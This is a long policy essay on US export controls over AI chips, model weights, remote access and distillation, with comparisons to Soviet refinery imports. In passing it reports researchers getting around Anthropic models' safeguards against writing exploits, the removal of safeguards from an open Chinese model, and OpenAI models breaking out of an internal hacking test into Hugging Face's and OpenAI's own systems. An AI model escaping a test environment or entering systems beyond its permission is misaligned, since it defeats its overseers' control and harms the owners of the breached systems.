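In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a worldwide licensing rule to regulate the "global diffusion" of advanced models and large groups of chips. About eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while most other countries were each limited to 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. The rule also covered some model weights. Companies and friendly governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it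 would not enforce the rule.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license for export to China because of its memory and connection speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and supplies it could no longer use. In July the administration reversed this decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. By then the Chinese government was questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

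On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that China could buy the H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The same day, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that a businessman had pleaded guilty to smuggling chips that included H200s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X scores just under 21,000. The H200's score is more than three times the threshold at which a chip still needs a license.

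The exporter has to show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. China can receive at most half as much of a given product, measured by total TPP, as American customers have received since the product went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive up to 500,000. This cap applies to each product separately, so AMD's sales would not use up Nvidia's allowance.

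Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." It was unclear whether Chinese officials wanted the sales. On the day the government posted the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that White House adviser David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

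The most recent rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally ends the worldwide rule of 2025 and requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. American companies with data centers in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies. In December 2026 a buyer in China could apply for H200s with some hope of success, but applications for the B200 and the rest of Nvidia's Blackwell generation still faced a presumption of denial.

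### Few suppliers

Many firms could build a cracking unit in the 1920s. A Soviet trust that disliked Winkler-Koch's price could write to Graver in Chicago or Vickers in England, and a good machine shop could make most of the parts.

Nobody has that kind of choice with advanced AI chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all design them, but rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make most of them. Three companies supply almost all high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it.

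Such a machine fires a laser at about 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss rather than with lenses. A competitor would have to reproduce the skills of ASML, Zeiss, and many other specialized suppliers.

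American law reaches these foreign companies because they use American technology. Under the bureau's foreign direct product rules, a chip from a factory in Taiwan can need an American license if the factory made it with American equipment or software. Reagan claimed similar power over General Electric's French licensee in 1982, but the French government ordered deliveries to go ahead. In 2023, by contrast, the Dutch and Japanese governments adopted their own controls on chipmaking machines. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government has not licensed one.

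ASML did sell China many machines of an older type, which use deep ultraviolet light and a film of water to sharpen the image. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing the same layer several times, though each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error. The MATCH Act would ban all further exports of these machines to China. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expected Congress to pass it and two other bills by the end of the year.

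### Smuggled chips

An AI chip is small, expensive and easy to relabel. The Texas case involved exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. According to prosecutors, workers replaced Nvidia's labels with a fake company's, and the shipping papers misidentified the goods.

Prosecutions show how smugglers work but give little indication of how many chips they move in total. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales, so the estimate has to draw on press reports, court papers and online advertisements.

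On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Senators pressed him for numbers, but he did not give any.

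In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied that Nvidia broke the rules. He wrote that, as far as he knew, the company had never supplied such chips to a buyer that it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China." This denial covers only what Nvidia believed about its direct customers, not what those customers did with the chips or whether Nvidia should have been more suspicious.

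### Sales to doubtful buyers

Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. McGuire, a former Biden administration official who now studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, summarizes its history, partly from reporting in the *New York Times*. In November 2023, three weeks after the bureau extended its controls to Chinese-owned companies abroad, a newly registered Singapore entity took over Megaspeed. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese technology company Alibaba then committed to becoming its main customer, and lenders supplied the billions of dollars for the chips.

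Sellers could ship chips to Megaspeed without a license because it was formally a Singaporean company. Investigators have not publicly established whether Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese owner or how many chips, if any, it sent on to China. Huang testified that he had not believed it was diverting chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire writes that it kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers.

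One possible source was an American affiliate of a sanctioned Chinese server maker. The controls apply to exports, so they do not stop a Chinese-owned company in the United States from buying chips there. It would need a license to ship them to its parent in China, but officials can check a shipment only if someone declares it.

At roughly $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, a billion dollars buys 25,000 to 33,000 chips, so a few companies like Megaspeed could handle as many as the think tank's middle estimate for all smuggling in 2024. That does not mean the chips went to China. If they stayed in data centers in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies used them over the internet, this may well have been legal.

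An even larger leak may have occurred at the factory. In 2024 analysts opened one of Huawei's AI processors and found a part made by TSMC, although American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. Another Chinese company had apparently ordered the parts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies later estimated that there were more than two million of them. Huawei's best chip at the time used two, so that was enough for up to a million chips, or fewer if some parts were faulty or Huawei ran short of memory.

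In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip until they have evidence that it isn't. The November 2026 rule leaves designers in China and some other countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

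### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The bureau had decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. No equipment crossed a border, and the customer received no controlled software or designs. Both opinions predate the large AI models that made rented computing valuable. Soviet oil trusts had no equivalent option, because they could not use American cracking plants remotely.

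The new rule requires a license for chips that will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that means more than 12 million TPP in total. The limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H200s

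DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had nearly three times that much computing power, so the limit is low enough to cover a serious training run, at least by late-2024 standards. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. But a company that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centers would seem to stay under the limit. It could run finished models on those chips, though training one large model across them would be slow and awkward.

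The bureau will review applications to rent large numbers of the chips to Chinese customers case by case, and recommendation systems for shopping and social media are exempt, so McGuire goes too far in writing that the rule "prohibited" China from renting them. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing these customers rent, so it is too early to say how much of it they will lose under the rule.

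Enforcement will also be difficult. Data center operators have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and the bureau has to trust their answers. As the Bucy report warned, sellers have little reason to report customers who break their promises, and an operator with several hundred expensive chips idle has even less reason to do so.

### Huawei's output and Shenzhen's lithography machine

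Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, and SMIC, a Chinese company that uses the older ASML machines, makes most of them. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. Both figures could be wrong, since Kessler was defending the controls and Huawei's plans depended on the supply of memory chips and on how many of SMIC's chips worked.

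Even so, Chinese chips have taken over much of the market that Nvidia lost. Huang, who was arguing for permission to sell in China, said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the country's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. His figure excludes smuggled chips and the many Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already owned, but it does show how little new legal business Nvidia had left.

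China's hardest problem is lithography. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine earlier that year. The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. Recruiters offered signing bonuses of roughly $420,000 to $700,000. The team took parts from older, second-hand ASML machines. Around a hundred recent graduates took components apart and put them back together while cameras recorded each step.

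The machine produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about eighteen years to get from its first prototype to chips on sale. The Chinese team may be faster because it knows which approach works and includes people who have done it before. But it lacks suppliers such as Zeiss, and the mirrors were reportedly among its main difficulties.

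Winkler-Koch's engineers mainly taught the Soviets how to run equipment, while the Shenzhen team hired people who knew how to design it. Chinese employers can offer such people jobs, and American rules on "US persons" do not apply to a retired engineer of Chinese origin in the Netherlands.

### Do controls speed up substitution?

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia, say that they help China build its own chip industry. A Chinese AI company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to use Huawei's chips, which need different software. If it can't buy from Nvidia, it buys from Huawei and helps pay for Huawei's next design. The same worry came up soon after the 2022 rule, when a member of Congress forwarded a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared concerns about controls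 that put American companies at a disadvantage.

Nvidia's lost market share and Huawei's planned expansion support this argument. But China set up a national fund to develop its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, so it would probably have tried to replace Nvidia eventually. Its government also discouraged companies from buying the H20 when the United States allowed sales again, and apparently did the same with the H200. If Chinese officials want their companies to buy Chinese chips even when better ones are available, selling more Nvidia chips will not stop China from replacing them.

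That evidence could also mean that Chinese officials lost interest in American chips because Washington had shown that it could cut them off at any time, and the H20 reversals gave them new reason to think so. If so, the controls caused the shift, and lifting them in 2026 came too late to undo it.

Supporters of the controls care more about the total amount of computing power in China. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 scored about 12,500. If Huawei made 200,000 to 300,000 of them, their combined score was 2.5 to 3.7 billion. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell processors in about a year, but he counted each chip as two because it joins two pieces of silicon. Nvidia therefore shipped three million chips, which at 36,000 each have a combined score of 108 billion. On these figures, Huawei's output was 2 to 4 percent of Nvidia's. The comparison leaves out other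 Chinese designers, but adding them would not close the gap.

In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. This gave supporters of the controls another piece of evidence, from someone who, unlike Nvidia or the bureau, had no obvious interest in making American policy look effective.

The same calculation applies to the H200 policy. Half a million H200s, the number in the example above, would have a combined score of 7.9 billion, two to three times Huawei's estimated output for 2025. China would gain far more computing power by buying them than it would lose if the purchases slowed Huawei down for a year. Huang argues that America is best served when the world's AI systems run on American technology. The sales would serve that aim, but they would also give up much of what the controls had achieved so far.

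Both sides can be right. The controls have probably given Chinese chipmakers customers and money they would otherwise have lacked, but they have also left China with much less computing power in the meantime. Which matters more depends largely on how soon Chinese factories can catch up, and their lack of extreme ultraviolet machines suggests that this will take years.

### The same five questions, for chips

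A buyer that TSMC turned away could try Samsung or Intel, the only other companies with comparable factories, but both also depend on ASML's machines and must follow American rules. The biggest difference between the two cases is that chips are easier to control because fewer parties have to agree. The American government needs the cooperation of a handful of companies in a few friendly countries, while controlling cracking plants in the 1920s would have meant persuading several countries and dozens of firms.

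Much about chipmaking is public. Universities teach it, and ASML's engineers have described extreme ultraviolet light sources at conferences for decades. But factories keep secret the thousands of settings needed to make most of the chips on a wafer work. The Dubbs patent also left out practical details, though far fewer.

China can already copy a chip's design, and Huawei's engineers can design their own chips. Copying the factory that makes them is much harder, and copying the machines inside it is harder still. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with pumps and furnaces, but China's machine industry is far stronger than the workshops of Podolsk and Grozny were.

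Chip production depends on people at every stage, but customers can install a finished chip without an Nvidia engineer, using online manuals. A control on chips therefore cannot work the way the 1939 recall of Universal's engineers did, which left the buyer with something half-built. Chipmaking machines, by contrast, need regular service and spare parts from the manufacturer.

Controls on extreme ultraviolet machines began before China had received any, but controls on the older machines and on AI chips began after China had bought large numbers of both. The delay matters less for chips than it did for refineries, because chips lose their value so quickly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors or their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would have failed in a year. Many of the faulty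 chips probably worked again after a restart, so the true rate is lower.

Newer chips make the old ones obsolete even sooner. The B200 has more than twice the H200's score and reached customers about a year after it. Soviet refiners could keep making ordinary gasoline in a Winkler-Koch unit long after 1932 if they maintained it, but a Chinese company that stockpiled A800s in 2023 has to keep finding new chips to stay competitive. American controls imposed after the first sale can therefore still affect what the company does.

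## 2025 to 2026: controls on model weights and on access to models

A company that has AI chips still needs a model to run on them. As of December 2026, the most capable models are American and closed. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. American officials have tried to control exports of the weights and, for eighteen days in June 2026, access to the answers. Chinese developers give away models that are some months behind the American ones.

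### A refinery and a file

The four refineries that went to the Soviet Union in 1943 came with about 100,000 tons of equipment. A model is a file. Suppose it has a trillion parameters, which is another name for weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, and a line carrying 10 gigabits a second moves it in about 13 minutes:

10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte = 8 × 10¹² bits

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

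Z.AI, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, has designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model's weights would take up about 3 terabytes, which could be copied in 40 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice it.

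Whoever holds the file still needs chips to run the model. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight are just enough to hold the terabyte. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, they cost $240,000 to $320,000. Eight chips can serve a small group of users, but a service for millions needs thousands.

A copied file also lacks the developer's later corrections, and the developer will probably replace the model within a year. A holder with good engineers can adapt the model through further training, which takes far less computing than starting over. But building a successor takes training data, code and experienced people, none of which come with the weights.

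### The weights rule that nobody enforced

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security put model weights on the American control list for the first time, as part of the worldwide rule that also limited most countries' chip purchases. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models." Dual-use models have both civilian and military applications.

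A closed model came under the rule if its training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. With 30,000 H200s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, a developer would reach that number in a little over three months. By the usual estimate, training takes six operations for each parameter in use and each token, a word or piece of a word, that the model reads. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and read 14.8 trillion tokens:

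6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3 was therefore at about one-thirtieth of the threshold.

Akin Gump, another law firm, pointed out that the rule did not cover open-weight models. A license requirement would be useless for a file that anyone can already download. The bureau also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so a Chinese company could have narrowed the American rule by releasing a more powerful open-weight model.

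The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* applied even to some weights that foreign companies trained abroad with American technology. It also described what American cloud companies should watch for when they helped a foreign-owned customer train a model above the threshold.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the rule, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind it. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and the law firm Pillsbury described companies making their own judgments about the risk of ignoring it. The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed it in November 2026, noting that it had "never been enforced." Licensing model weights was therefore never tested, and the repeal also deleted the category for them, Morrison Foerster reported.

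### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. The letter required a license before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use two of the company's models, Mythos and Fable. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that stopped the models from finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. These details come from Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

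On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos. On June 30 the department lifted the restrictions on both models, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

The legal basis was weak, because the letter contradicted Commerce's earlier opinions that remote access was not an export. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for a license requirement of this kind that covered every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the requirement. Congress was then considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce authority over remote access. This suggests that some members thought Commerce did not already have that authority.

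In practice, the letter worked immediately. Anthropic could withdraw its models from every customer in the world because none of them had the weights. In 1939, by contrast, the State Department could ask Universal Oil Products to stop building at Grozny, but it could not switch off the units already running.

In December 2026 no category on the American control list covers model weights as such. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales affects them indirectly. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, it makes exporters check that companies renting out the chips follow restrictions that include limits on transferring weights. Commerce could also send another letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Stealing weights breaks ordinary laws against computer intrusion and trade secret theft.

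### Theft and leaks

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, lists 38 distinct ways an attacker might get at a developer's weights. The best-documented losses were simpler than most of these. In February 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of its older models.

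Neither was the strongest model of its time. But the developer had first given both files to people it trusted, so licensing those recipients would not have prevented the leaks.

The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. With a limit of, say, 10 megabits a second, the terabyte that took 13 minutes would take more than nine days. A thief might still get it out, but security staff would have much longer to notice.

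Chip controls offer little protection if a government steals a model. A spy agency that wants the model only for its own hackers doesn't have to serve the public, so it can run it on a few servers.

### Giving the weights away

Most models that have crossed borders did so because their developers published them. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that one such release, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had set off a year's worth of policy debate within days.

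Publishing the weights has commercial appeal for a Chinese developer because a foreign company that would never send its customers' data to Beijing may be happy to run a Chinese model on its own servers. The Chinese government also encourages the practice. Its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence," according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models together with the House committee on China.

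Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The committees give a more recent comparison, for hacking only. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier because it was too dangerous.

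The gap is probably not five months for every skill. Anthropic says that Zhipu trained its model on the hacking abilities of American models in particular, and a developer that concentrates on one skill may fall further behind in others. The comparison also starts from the date Anthropic announced its model, but developers have models internally before they announce them.

The committees report that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in the fall of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A developer can suspend a criminal's account on its own service, but it cannot stop the criminal from running published weights elsewhere.

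On the other hand, independent researchers can examine an open model in ways that closed developers seldom allow, and small companies can adapt it without asking permission. Open models also give their users some protection against governments. Everyone who relied on Fable lost access to it on June 12, while people running open models were unaffected. For customers outside the United States, that is a strong reason to choose an open model even if it is somewhat weaker.

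### Sixteen million exchanges

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can be done without breaking into a company's systems or having the model's published weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

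In that February 2026 post, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Fortune (2026) left open where the line falls between this and standard industry practice. American developers have also trained models on large amounts of other people's writing without asking.

In a joint advisory in September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added Alibaba, Z.AI and StepFun to the list and put the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the true cost of the data.

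Some of the agencies' details cannot be right as written. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. R1 had already come out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but then their dates are wrong.

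DeepSeek had answered an earlier form of the accusation in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed its paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had been trained on web pages containing text generated by other AI systems. Their reply concerned only R1 and OpenAI, and does not address the later claims about Claude.

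### What distillation passes on

If the answers in Anthropic's count averaged 1,000 tokens, the three companies collected about 16 billion tokens. The answers would have cost $240,000 at Anthropic's list price for its mid-range model, $15 per million tokens. V3's basic training used more than 900 times as much text. Claude's answers could therefore have been only a small part of these models' training text, though perhaps an unusually valuable part.

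Early research suggested that copying answers achieves little. Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters thought they were about as good as ChatGPT. But on tests of factual knowledge and coding, the models hardly improved except on the kinds of task that the copied answers covered.

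DeepSeek got far better results from the method in 2025, using its own R1 as the teacher. Its researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, against 79.8 percent for R1. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model by trial and error instead, as they had trained R1, it solved only 47 percent.

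The two results are compatible. The Qwen model had probably already been trained on plenty of mathematics and needed examples of how to work through a long problem step by step. The small models of 2023 lacked the knowledge, and a few million words of answers could not supply it. So distillation seems to work best for a developer that has already built a strong base model, which takes chips and skilled people. It saves that developer much of the expensive trial and error, but the developer still depends on someone else to train the next teacher model. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more large-scale trial-and-error training.

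Distillation also undermines any control based on a computing threshold. A student model can acquire an ability without repeating the computation that first produced it, so two models on opposite sides of the 10²⁶-operation threshold could be about equally capable. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) says distillation could also make controls on chips less effective.

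### Blocking the distillers

The three agencies recommended that American developers watch for suspicious accounts and share what they find. They also suggested subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make the data less useful. If a developer wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer will get worse answers without being told.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one measure that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. Anthropic can count only the distillers it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller.

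The Chinese developer Z.AI meant to release its flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and did not. A person familiar with the project told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These accounts are anonymous, and companies have reason to blame others for their delays. If the accounts are accurate, though, American developers have slowed a competitor by changing their own products, without a new law against distillation.

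Z.AI did release a smaller model on November 23. It has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, its engineers have made progress through better design despite a shortage of data and computing power.

The government has done less than its language suggests. According to Zhou, Commerce had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. American exporters need a license to supply companies on that list, and Zhipu has been on it since January 2025 for other reasons. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress in November to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and called for sanctions on the Chinese laboratories involved.

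### Chinese models in American companies

AI technology also moves from China to the United States. Airbnb told the two House committees that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so trade statistics would not show this use.

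In their November 2026 report, the committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared these models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen argue that models could be worse, because a company can download one, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. They want the United States to develop its own models that companies can download and adapt. Smalley (2026) asked the American companies in the report for comment for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and none answered immediately.

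The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, far less than the years the chairmen warn about. A company can also keep running the version it has if the Chinese developer changes its terms, as some developers have begun to do with new licenses for large commercial users. The better argument is that a model keeps the effects of its training wherever it runs, and ordinary tests may not reveal hidden behavior.

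*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who said that the inquiry was politically motivated and would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

### China's draft list

China may soon restrict its own AI exports. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

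Lutnick's letter in June had treated this kind of access as an export. On open models, however, the Chinese draft resembles the American rule of January 2025. It exempts technology that developers have already made public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

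If the ministry later refused licenses for the strongest open models, it would withhold from American companies the same models that Garbarino and Moolenaar want them to stop depending on. It would also give up the foreign influence that the State Council wants, so it will probably use the power sparingly. But it might refuse a license for a model as good at hacking as Zhipu's.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

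A developer can also decline to release a model at all, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In June 2026 the government approved a later model, Mythos 5, for American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The same month, at the government's request, another American developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners.

Restricting a model to a few chosen partners closes the route that has been hardest to police, because distillers cannot query the model. It also gives defenders time. If an open model catches up after five months, as Zhipu's did in hacking, companies with early access to the closed model will have had five months to find and fix flaws in their software. But the developer gives up income that would pay for chips and research, and outsiders have less chance to find the model's faults. The restriction also leaves the developer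 and its partners with abilities that nobody else has.

A model can still do harm when its developer keeps it internal. Hansen recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an internal test of their hacking skills and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network. No customer was involved. Theft also remains a danger, and a model that its owner considers too dangerous to sell is an attractive target.

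Withholding models therefore makes most sense for a limited time and a specific purpose, such as repairing software before attackers have the same tools. It can keep an ability out of foreign hands permanently only if every other capable developer also withholds its models, and Chinese developers have been publishing theirs.

### Weights and the five questions

Only a few companies, all of them American, can supply the most capable models. The market for slightly less capable models looks more like the one for cracking units in the 1920s. DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and if one had refused to supply it, DoorDash could have gone to another.

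An open release leaves out much less than Dubbs's patent did, because the published weights contain every number the model needs to run. Developers usually disclose less about how they chose the training data.

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them perfectly, whereas the workshops at Podolsk struggled to copy a furnace. A buyer of weights can complete the first stage of absorption in an afternoon, but needs more than the weights to go further.

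Winkler-Koch sent engineers with its cracking units, but a company can use an open model without anyone from the developer. Airbnb, for example, used Alibaba's Qwen without a contract with Alibaba. With an open model, the American government therefore has no engineers to recall, unlike in 1939.

The timing of a control matters more for weights than it did for refineries. A developer can withhold a model before release, and it can cut off access to a closed model at any time. Once the developer publishes the weights, a government can try to keep users from getting better chips or the next version, but users can keep running the version they have.

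## 2022 to 2026: training methods and the people who know them

Published weights give users a working model but not instructions for making the next one. A laboratory's knowledge of how to train models is partly in its code and internal documents and partly in its employees' heads. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that go into a leading AI company's research, and a new team has to learn how to do most of them. American export controls barely cover this knowledge. Companies protect it mainly by keeping it unpublished, and by suing or going to the police when someone takes it.

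### What a laboratory knows

Developers collect far more text than they use, and much of their skill lies in choosing what to keep. In 2024 Meta disclosed that about half of the training text for its Llama 3 models was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent was code and 8 percent was in languages other than English. OpenAI discloses much less about GPT-5.6. It lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and trainers, and mentions "rigorous filtering." Competitors already know that filtering matters, so they would learn more from a description of what the filters remove.

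Keeping thousands of chips running is a separate skill. In a large training run the chips work in step, so when one fails they all stop, and engineers restart from the last saved copy of the model. Meta's Llama 3 run broke down unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, yet Meta kept the chips doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time. If engineers saved a copy every hour, an average failure would waste half an hour on each of the run's 16,384 chips, or 8,192 chip-hours, which would cost about $20,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Saving more often wastes less work but slows the run down. Oil refiners faced a similar tradeoff when they decided how long to run a still before cleaning it.

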